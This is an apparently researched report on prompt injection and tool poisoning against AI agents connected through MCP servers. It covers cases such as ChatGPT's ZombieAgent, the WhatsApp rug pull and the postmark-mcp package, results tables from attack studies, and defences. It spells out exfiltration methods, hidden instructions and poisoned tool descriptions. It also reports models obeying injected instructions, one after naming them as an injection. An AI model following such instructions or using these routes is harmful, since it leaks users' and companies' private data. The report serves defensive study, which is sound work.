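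The engineer needs access to internal data for some tasks, but not for summarising a stranger's ticket. The chatbot still had all the engineer's permissions. Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking or flagging calls that create, add or edit anything, which would have stopped the data from leaving by this route. They also found many companies' support portals with an ordinary web search. This shows that the portals are easy to find, but not how many of the companies let a chatbot read the tickets submitted there.

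In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Willison contrasts the finding with Atlassian's claim that its server works "all while keeping data secure". In an undated note to customers, Atlassian calls using MCP clients "a customer-elected action" and recommends giving the AI as little access as possible, having a person approve every change, and logging what the AI does. The note contains a general warning about prompt injection but no mention of the demonstration and no announcement of a change to the server, which leaves the precautions to customers.

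Atlassian's content can also endanger people who read it through another company's product. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) reports that Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed on 1 August 2025 that an injection delivered through a Jira MCP server could compromise Cursor. A programmer who asks Cursor to work on a Jira ticket may have passwords and keys on the same computer.

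### ChatGPT's connectors and the cases of 2026

The best-documented case published in 2026 involves ChatGPT's connectors, which link the chatbot to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026 under the name ZombieAgent.

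The attack built on an earlier one, ShadowLeak, which Babo had found with two colleagues. They hid instructions in an email in white text on a white background. When the user asked ChatGPT's research agent to work with the inbox, the agent added private data to a web address and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's own computers, so security software at the user's company had nothing to detect. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as given.

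For ZombieAgent, Babo supplied a separate, complete web address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could spell out the private data by opening these addresses in the right order, without changing any of them. OpenAI's rule covered the contents of each request, but the choice and order of requests also carried information. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do an ordinary task in Gmail. The permission was too broad because ChatGPT could read the whole inbox and open addresses supplied by a stranger in the same conversation.

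Two more findings from 2026 involve public forms like the publisher's. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, summarises reports from April that text entered in a SharePoint form could make Microsoft's Copilot email customer data to an outsider. Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar weakness involving the public form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. Microsoft and Salesforce have since patched their products.

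### Demonstrations and real victims

The attacks on GitHub, Supabase, Atlassian and ChatGPT were demonstrations by researchers. Invariant Labs used invented personal details in its own repositories. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

Accounts differ on whether attackers exploited the Copilot and Agentforce vulnerabilities. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, says that they "were exploited in practice". But an AI system generated that text. Aviatrix attributes the discovery to researchers and describes only what an attacker could have done. The OECD entry may describe a researcher's successful test as a real theft.

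In one case involving real users, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for sensitive data from the computers they ran on, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described this as a measure against abuse of its service and said in December that it would stop. The hidden instructions came from a large, legitimate company that many users would have trusted.

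By contrast, most confirmed victims of MCP incidents were harmed by more familiar flaws. For example, an attacker used a flaw in the MCP server of the German web host Mittwald to steal customers' session tokens and compromise 56 of their projects (David, 2026, *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*).

The lack of confirmed thefts through hidden instructions is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. Scanning the internet can reveal a missing login check, but an injected ticket leaves a record of an employee reading tickets and sending a reply. The publisher would probably notice only if someone read the replies or if the outsider used the data.

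### Does MCP itself make the attacks more successful?

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested whether models follow injected instructions more often when their tools use MCP. They used 847 attacks, of which they adapted 710 from two existing test collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 themselves. They targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. Of the five servers in the tests, four handled files, code, databases and Slack messages, and the researchers built the fifth to attack the others.

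For comparison, they connected the same tools directly to the models, without MCP, and used the same attack texts. The success rate is the share of attacks that achieved their aim:

| Type of attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in content the model retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
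| One server's text triggers another server's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Server sends its own prompt to the model | Not applicable | 67.2% | Not applicable |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The abstract gives the increase as "23-41%". These are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase, 16.6 points, which was for the kind of attack most like the outsider's ticket. The last kind needs a malicious server and uses sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. For that kind, the researchers also measured how often private data leaked, and the rate was lower than the success rate for every model, so a successful attack in the table did not necessarily leak data. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, 58.3% of the attacks succeeded but only 42.1% extracted data.

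Maloyan and Namiot conclude that MCP's design is at fault, mainly because nothing separates one server's text from another's tools. Supabase disagrees, calling the problem "a property of how LLMs interact with tools" and not specific to MCP. The experiment doesn't settle this. A model receives only the text that the host makes from the protocol's messages, so some of the difference may come from how the test software presented that text. More than a quarter of the attacks succeeded over direct connections without MCP, which also supports Supabase's view to some extent.

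The disagreement affects the remedy, because if the fault is in the protocol, a new version could fix it for everyone. Maloyan and Namiot propose such a fix, which reduced the overall attack success rate to 12.4% in their tests. They attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to instructions in content that the model had legitimately retrieved, a problem they say no protocol can solve. Even by their account, the publisher's tickets would still be dangerous under a new version of MCP.

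### The parasitic toolchain study

Zhao and colleagues studied how an attacker can combine tools that are harmless separately. They call this a parasitic toolchain attack and divide it into three phases. The model reads the attacker's text with one tool, collects private data with a second, and sends the data out with a third. These phases correspond closely to Willison's three conditions, and the researchers counted how many published tools could be used in each phase.

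They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two online directories and a public list. A language model judged from the descriptions which tools could perform one of the three phases, and three people checked its answers. This left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had an AI application call each candidate, and they kept only those that worked as expected:

| Phase | Tools confirmed | Servers with at least one |
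|---|---|---|
| Reading outside content | 487 | 128 |
| Reading private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sending data out | 190 | 96 |
| Any of the three | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

These tools, such as one that sends email, work as intended. Such a count would probably include all three of the publisher's tools. The census measures how easily a user can assemble the three conditions by installing ordinary software.

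Only two servers covered all three phases on their own, which seems low given that GitHub's and Supabase's did. The researchers included only servers they could start on their own computer with a single command, and they couldn't test about 30% of the collection because those servers required accounts with outside services. Servers that connect to a company's private data often need such an account, so the census probably undercounts the riskiest servers.

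The researchers tested the attack in practice on ten chains of three popular tools each. They set Cursor to run tools without confirmation, put instructions on a web page or in an email, and asked Cursor to read the page or email. An attempt counted as successful only if private data reached the intended recipient. They tried each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the file through Gmail, worked eight times out of ten.

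One chain that never worked combined a tool for reading web pages with one for work schedules and another for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers conclude that a model is easier to mislead when the tools plausibly belong together. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a chain made entirely of Microsoft 365 email tools worked only three times out of ten.

### How newer models did

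Zhao and colleagues then tried the most successful chain on different models in up to five AI applications. They used three versions of the instructions: a forceful one, a polite one and one encoded so that it looked like random characters. Each combination got five attempts. Added up by model, the results are:

| Model | Attempts that leaked data |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 |
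| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 (15%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 (16%) |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 (75%) |

The choice of model made a large difference, and in at least one case the application did too. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex, but in only 3 of 60 in the other four applications. The encoded instructions worked less often than the other two versions but succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter that looks for suspicious words would probably have missed the encoded instructions.

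The two perfect scores are encouraging, but 75 attempts are too few to rule out an attack success rate of a few percent. Even a rate that low would matter, because outsiders can send unlimited tickets through the publisher's contact form. Every model also received the same three texts, whereas a real attacker could keep rewording the instructions until a particular model followed them. The task was fairly conspicuous too, since a request to email a private file has little reason to appear on a web page.

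In the previous section's consent experiment, less conspicuous requests misled Claude Haiku 4.5, a model of the same generation, when they were placed on a page the agent had to read for its task. A request inside a support ticket has a similar advantage, because the employee's chatbot is meant to read and answer tickets.

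## Malicious servers and altered tool descriptions

The descriptions of all connected tools are in the model's context window from the start, whereas a support ticket enters only when a tool returns it. If one connected server is malicious, its descriptions can influence what the model does with data from all the others. The publisher can't prevent this by securing its own server, because its subscribers decide which other servers to connect.

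Suppose Anna still has the free packaging glossary connected. The publisher's server rejects tokens issued for the glossary, so the glossary's dishonest operator targets the model instead. He changes the description of his `define_term` tool so that the model will send recent search results with each term, supposedly as background. Anna searches the publisher's archive and then asks what "fluting" means. The model calls `define_term` and includes a page from a paid market report. The two servers never exchange a message, and the publisher's log shows an ordinary search.

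### Instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection in which the instructions are in a tool's definition rather than in a ticket or web page. Users seldom read these definitions, and many hosts show little more than the tool's name when they call it.

The attacker can write instructions that take effect only when a trigger appears in the conversation. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how a tool description can make the model forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The trigger can also be something valuable, such as text that looks like an API key. The server behaves normally until the trigger appears.

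A malicious server can have the model send data out through a legitimate server's tools, without receiving the data itself. *Security Advisory*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, describes such a route in a Slack server that Anthropic published but no longer maintains. When the model posted a message containing a link, Slack fetched the linked page to show a preview, which sent any data in the link's address to an outside website. That data could have come from any other server in the conversation.

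### The WhatsApp demonstration

On 7 April 2025, researchers used a harmless-looking tool to steal WhatsApp messages. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a user who has connected Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that offers a fact of the day. The user sees a one-line description of the fact tool and approves the tool.

The second time the server starts, it supplies a different description, with instructions for using the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. Under these instructions, the model should replace the recipient with a certain phone number, supposedly a proxy, and add earlier messages to the text. When the user next sends a message, the model sends it to the attacker along with the chat history. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent this, because the messages leave through the user's own account.

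The attack needs only the fact tool's description and the model never calls the tool, so running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have stopped the attack. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the stolen text was out of view to the right of the word "Hi". Invariant Labs says the attack can take the user's entire chat history, but this applies only to history already in the context window. In the demonstration, that history came from an earlier request to list chats.

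The researchers also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions. This was harder, because the original wording failed and the message worked only after they disguised it as the end of a database record. Even then, it exposed only the user's contacts. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool results. If so, a malicious server has an advantage over the outsider who writes a ticket.

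### Definitions that change after approval

Security researchers call a change like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration a rug pull. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), a server can change its definitions after the user has approved them, and the client has no built-in way to detect this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, adds that current clients don't alert users to such changes.

The operator of a remote server can alter a tool's description at any time without the user installing anything. The operator can also show the altered description only to one company's employees, or for only an hour. A security reviewer who connects from another account would see the harmless version.

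### Tools with imitated names

A malicious server can also offer a tool that the model calls by mistake in place of another. If the glossary operator names a tool `search_archive` and describes it as more complete than the publisher's, Anna's chatbot may use it for her next search. The operator then learns what she is researching and can return false results. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the names differ, since the model may select whichever tool seems more relevant.

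A host can prevent two tools from having the same name by adding the server's name to each tool's name or by refusing the duplicate. Neither measure stops a tool with a different but misleading name, such as `search_full_archive`.

Better models may not solve this problem. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP, the related system for tools in web pages. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were usually less vulnerable than older ones to attacks that relied on persuasive wording, and in one test the average attack success rate fell from 35% to 17%. Attacks on the way WebMCP registers tools still succeeded almost every time.

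### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a malicious MCP server copied real users' emails. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied this code and uploaded it to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, as `postmark-mcp`. The name was available because Postmark, as it later explained, had never published its server on npm.

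Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, confirms that the package became malicious in that version.

The model called the right tool with the right recipient, and the server's code added the copy afterwards, so this was not a prompt injection. A confirmation box would have shown an ordinary email, and the tool's description could stay the same.

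The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the 15 clean versions covered only two days, whereas Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust built up over months.

The number of victims is unknown. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, but this doesn't show how many people used the package. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, which it calls a guess. It assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and counts these as 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails each a day. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies would have kept sending him emails until their owners removed them.

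### Seven AI applications against four attacks

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, connected a malicious server to seven AI applications and tried four poisoned descriptions:

- A tool for adding two numbers had an extra text argument, and its description instructed the model to read files containing credentials and put their contents there.
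- A logging tool claimed priority over all others and recorded the user's request and the name of each tool called.
- A tool for checking an account balance instructed the model to show a link with a harmless label that would send the account number to the attacker.
- A configuration tool instructed the model to download a script from the internet and run it.

"Partial" means that the attack ran but with warnings or limits:

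| Application | Model | Reading files | Logging | Misleading link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Several (default setting) | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
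| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

The applications blocked 16 of the 28 attacks. Five succeeded fully, four of them in Cursor. The logging attack matters most to the publisher because it would reveal subscribers' archive queries to another server.

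Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. The table offers some support, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked the file-reading attack in Claude Desktop and Continue but only partly in Claude Code. However, the applications did not all use the same model, and Cursor's poor result may be partly due to the models it selected. Several blocked attacks also had little to do with the application's defences. The model's refusals were Claude Desktop's main protection, and the researchers count the link as blocked in Gemini CLI and Claude Code because a terminal displays only text.

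Cursor and Cline ran the remote script only when explicitly told to, so that result is weaker than it looks. All of these programs have also had almost a year of updates since the tests.

### Recent models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in July 2026. The researchers combined 18 models with 12 ways of connecting them to tools, mostly software frameworks for building AI agents, and tested each combination against 45 attacks, most of them in tool descriptions. They gave the model an ordinary task and connected it to two servers, a legitimate one with tools for files and web requests and a malicious one. They also planted a secret in a file and ran a web server to act as the attacker.

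An attack usually counted as successful if the model opened a planted file or put the secret or the attacker's address in a tool call. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the models differed greatly:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 (0.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 (1.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 (1.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 (3.6%) |
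| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 (12.4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 of 530 (12.5%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 (43.7%) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 (49.7%) |

The best models have improved considerably. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which tested earlier models with different attacks, found that poisoned descriptions led Claude 4 Sonnet to run harmful commands 96% of the time and GPT-4o 98% of the time. But in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the instructions as a prompt injection and then carried them out anyway.

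The secret reached the researchers' web server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. This figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 cases the model called one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call in the test. A real attacker would already have had any data the model put in the call.

A model with a low score may still be unsafe. DeepSeek R1 followed only 3.6% of these attacks, but it leaked data in 75% of attempts in the toolchain study by Zhao and colleagues. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether the models could complete the tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely managed to use its tools would look secure. They also gave every model the same attacks, based on published techniques that newer models may have seen in training.

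The frameworks added almost no protection, and none of them inspected tool descriptions. In nine of the 12 set-ups, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. With one framework, Pydantic AI, only 16.6% succeeded, mostly because it does not allow two tools to be registered under the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks.

### Pynt's 92% estimate

In July 2025, the security company Pynt estimated that the risk rises from 9% with one MCP server to 92% with ten. Pynt (2025) examined 281 popular server set-ups from public documentation and open-source projects. Of these, 72% offered a sensitive function, such as running code or changing files, and 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, such as email or web pages. Pynt classed the 9% with both traits as high risk.

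The 9% is therefore the share of set-ups with a dangerous combination of features, not the chance that somebody will attack them or that an attack will work. But VentureBeat reported that ten servers create "a 92% probability of exploitation".

If each server had an independent 9% chance of being high risk, the chance of at least one among ten would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Pynt's figure should be higher than this, because Pynt also counts cases in which one server accepts untrusted input and another has the sensitive function. The effect of these pairs can be calculated from Pynt's own percentages. Of the servers, 87% accept no untrusted input, 28% have no sensitive function and 24% have neither trait. For *n* servers chosen at random, the chance of having both traits somewhere among them is:

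1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

| Servers | Pynt's estimate | Independent 9% risks | Random choice, counting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

Pairs account for less than half of the gap at ten servers. Even if every server had a sensitive function, ten random servers would have only a 75% chance of including one that accepts untrusted input. To reach 92%, about 22% of servers would have to accept such input, rather than 13%. People may well choose email and web tools more often than chance, but Pynt's published summaries don't mention adjusting for this. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the study's author, Golan Yosef, did not disclose his formula.

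Pynt's figures for three, five and ten servers closely match 1 − 0.78ⁿ, the probability that at least one of n servers is dangerous if each has a 22% chance of being dangerous on its own. 22% is the sum of 13% and 9%, which would count the high-risk servers twice. This may be a coincidence, since the same formula gives 39% for two servers, while Pynt reports 36%. Pynt is right that each added server can complete a dangerous combination, and it demonstrated several such attacks, but its 92% figure for ten servers is not a sound basis for estimating a company's risk.

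### Reviewed registries

A registry that checks servers before listing them can catch impostors. If npm had required proof that the uploader represented Postmark, the copied package could not have used that name. Users can make a similar check by following a link to the server on the company's own website.

Registries find it harder to judge whether a server is harmless. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, which rejected only 20 of their 45 attacks and also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely mentioned another tool by name, which honest developers do to help the model choose between tools. Reviewers can read a local server's code, but they can't see what a remote server runs. A server can also change after passing review, so Huang and colleagues recommend repeating the scans.

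### Pinned definitions and renewed consent

A host can detect changed definitions by pinning them. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its name, description and schema. It recomputes the hash whenever it receives the tool list, and if the hash has changed, it blocks the tool until the user has seen the change and consented again. Pinning would have exposed the WhatsApp attack at the second launch, but it can't help if the description was malicious when the user first approved it.

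Renewed consent works only if the requests are rare and easy to understand. Honest developers often reword descriptions, and a user who has approved ten harmless changes may not read the eleventh. The host should show exactly what has changed, and an employer could have an administrator review changes for all staff.

Pinning a tool's definition doesn't prevent changes to the code behind it. Users of a local server can also pin the package version, which would have kept existing users of `postmark-mcp` on a harmless one. However, they then miss security fixes unless someone reviews and installs each update. The operator of a remote server can change the code at any time without changing the definition.

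Software makers disagree about who should provide these checks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about tool poisoning and related flaws to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP SDK replied that the protection against changed definitions is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". LangChain said its library is supposed to pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft argued that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.

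Microsoft's argument is reasonable for local servers, because a malicious program on the user's machine can often steal files without deceiving a model. It is less convincing for remote servers, because the glossary operator can't run code on Anna's computer or open the publisher's archive, and the poisoned description gives him access to data he could not otherwise reach.

### Signed definitions

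Huang and colleagues propose that servers sign their tool definitions cryptographically. The host could then verify that a definition came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody had altered it since. This protects against tampering with an honest developer's definition on its way to the user. It also exposes impostors, provided the host knows which key belongs to which company.

A signature shows who wrote a definition but doesn't show that it is harmless. The glossary operator can sign his poisoned description with his own key, and the signature will be valid. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed every version, including the one that copied emails. Signing still makes it harder for an author to deny responsibility, and it lets a registry block everything signed with a dishonest developer's key.

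### Separate sessions for sensitive servers

The most dependable protection against poisoned descriptions is to keep sensitive and untrusted servers in separate conversations. If Anna searches the archive in a session with only the publisher's server connected, the glossary's description never enters that context window. This works even if the description is new, signed and cleverly worded, because neither the model nor a scanner has to recognise it as poisoned.

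The separation has to cover everything the host carries between conversations. Shaikh and Montaruli list memory stores among the places where poisoned text can survive after a session ends. Anna could also defeat the separation by pasting a passage from the archive into a conversation with the glossary connected. The separation doesn't protect against a server like `postmark-mcp`, which receives the data because the user means to send it there.

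Separate sessions also remove much of the convenience of connecting several servers. A support employee who needs a customer's ticket and delivery record together may have to connect both servers, and each must then be trustworthy enough to receive the other's data. The publisher can enforce such rules on its employees' chatbots but can only recommend them to subscribers.

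## Protections against injected instructions

Separate sessions keep the glossary's description away from the archive, but they can't keep an outsider's ticket away from other customers' tickets, because the publisher's own server returns both and a support employee needs both. To stop instructions in the ticket from taking effect, developers can train the model to ignore them, screen the ticket before the model reads it, or require the employee's approval before the model acts on it. They can also build the chatbot so that text from a ticket can't determine which tools run or where data goes.

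### Training the model to resist

Developers train a model to resist injected instructions by giving it an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, and planting instructions in one of the emails. They reward the model for finishing the task and penalise it for obeying the planted instructions. The model learns only while it still sometimes obeys them, so developers need a steady supply of new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to produce such attacks. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, and progress by either one makes the other's task harder.

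GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through this kind of training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI tested the model with the same kind of attacker it had used in training, so other attackers may succeed more often than this figure suggests.

Attacks from outside the company are a harder test. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Gray Swan worked on the study with the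 US government's centre for testing AI, the centre's British counterpart and several AI developers.

Gray Swan also selects attacks from its contests and tries them on newer models. Three sets of results give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).
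- OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer.
- A public tracker that Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, with figures reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Results | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
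| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with 20.0% and 27.0%. The two developers must have used different attacks or settings, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 resists injection four times as well as Astra. Comparisons within one set of results are more reliable, and in both sets the new model's rate was about two thirds lower than its predecessor's. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also does private testing for AI developers.

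A model's resistance also depends on its task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Resistance may be weaker still in office work. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as company assistants in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, has a commercial interest in AI security, and its test may count more outcomes as failures than Gray Swan's does. But the result is plausible, because business documents contain many legitimate requests, which can make injected ones hard to distinguish.

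The publisher pays nothing for a model's trained resistance to injected instructions and has no control over it. The publisher can choose the model its support staff use, but a subscriber may connect one that follows injected instructions from nearly every determined attacker.

### Many attempts

Because an outsider can keep sending tickets, the success rate of a single attempt says little about the danger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate in Anthropic's tests as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

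1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At 0.2%, the rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5, about 350 independent attempts would give the outsider an even chance.

Real attempts are not independent, as published results for several Claude models show. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last column applies the formula above to the rate for one attempt:

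| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In a test with 100 scenarios, attacks might succeed 1% of the time on average. If the success rate is 1% in every scenario, 100 attempts on each will break about 63 of them. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the average is still 1%, but the same attempts will break only that one. Real tests fall between these extremes.

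This offers the publisher limited reassurance, because the publisher has only one support desk and doesn't know whether its arrangement is one of the easy ones.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. They can reuse what worked elsewhere, so an outsider who has practised on his own copy of a chatbot may need only one ticket to succeed. In the contest, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

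### Detectors that screen tool results

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads a tool result before the host adds it to the context window. It estimates how likely the text is to contain injected instructions. If the estimate is above a threshold, the host can remove the text or warn the user. Microsoft sells a detector called Prompt Shields and combines it with spotlighting, a way of marking untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request.

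Raising the detector's threshold spares more honest customers but lets more attacks through. Suppose the publisher receives 10,000 tickets in a month, ten of which contain an attack, and its detector catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest tickets. It will stop nine attacks and about 100 honest tickets. About eleven of every twelve flagged tickets will be harmless, and the employee who checks them may soon stop expecting to find an attack.

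Developers have often tested detectors on a fixed list of attacks written before the detector existed, but a real attacker can study the detector first. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, several of them detectors, using both automated search and human attackers. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had shown attack success rates close to zero for most of the 12.

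An attacker who can run a copy of the detector, or see which messages it blocks, can keep rewording the text until the detector's estimate drops below the threshold. The detector still makes the attack harder, because the text must also persuade the chatbot's model. But when both programs are language models, wording that misleads one may well mislead the other.

Anthropic's later results compare attack success rates with its safeguards on and off. In its browser product, these safeguards include classifiers that scan untrusted content. For Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, they cut the success rate of a single attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, they cut the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed only from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not. The models and tasks also differ, so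 the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap between the two results.

A detector that receives only the ticket also has no record of what the employee asked for, so it can't determine whether a request in the ticket is proper.

### Asking the user before a call

The host can also show the employee each tool call and wait for her to approve it. No program has to recognise an attack for this to work, but she has to see what the call will do, and current approval boxes often make that difficult.

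Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline include every argument in the box, but the user has to scroll horizontally to read a long one. The WhatsApp attack hid the stolen messages in the same way. Cline and Claude Code show a tool's description when the user sets up the server, but not when the model calls the tool. Five of the seven applications did not check descriptions for suspicious content, leaving that to the user and the model.

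Even a complete box doesn't show the employee that the model is trying to call `post_reply` because of the text of ticket 4190 and not because she asked it to. For a reply to a customer, the box should show the recipient, the full text and the tickets it draws on.

Security researchers often say that people approve requests out of habit. Huang and colleagues assume this in their description of the attacker but don't measure it. The best figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention. But they watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong, which is too late if the first wrong step is an email to an outsider.

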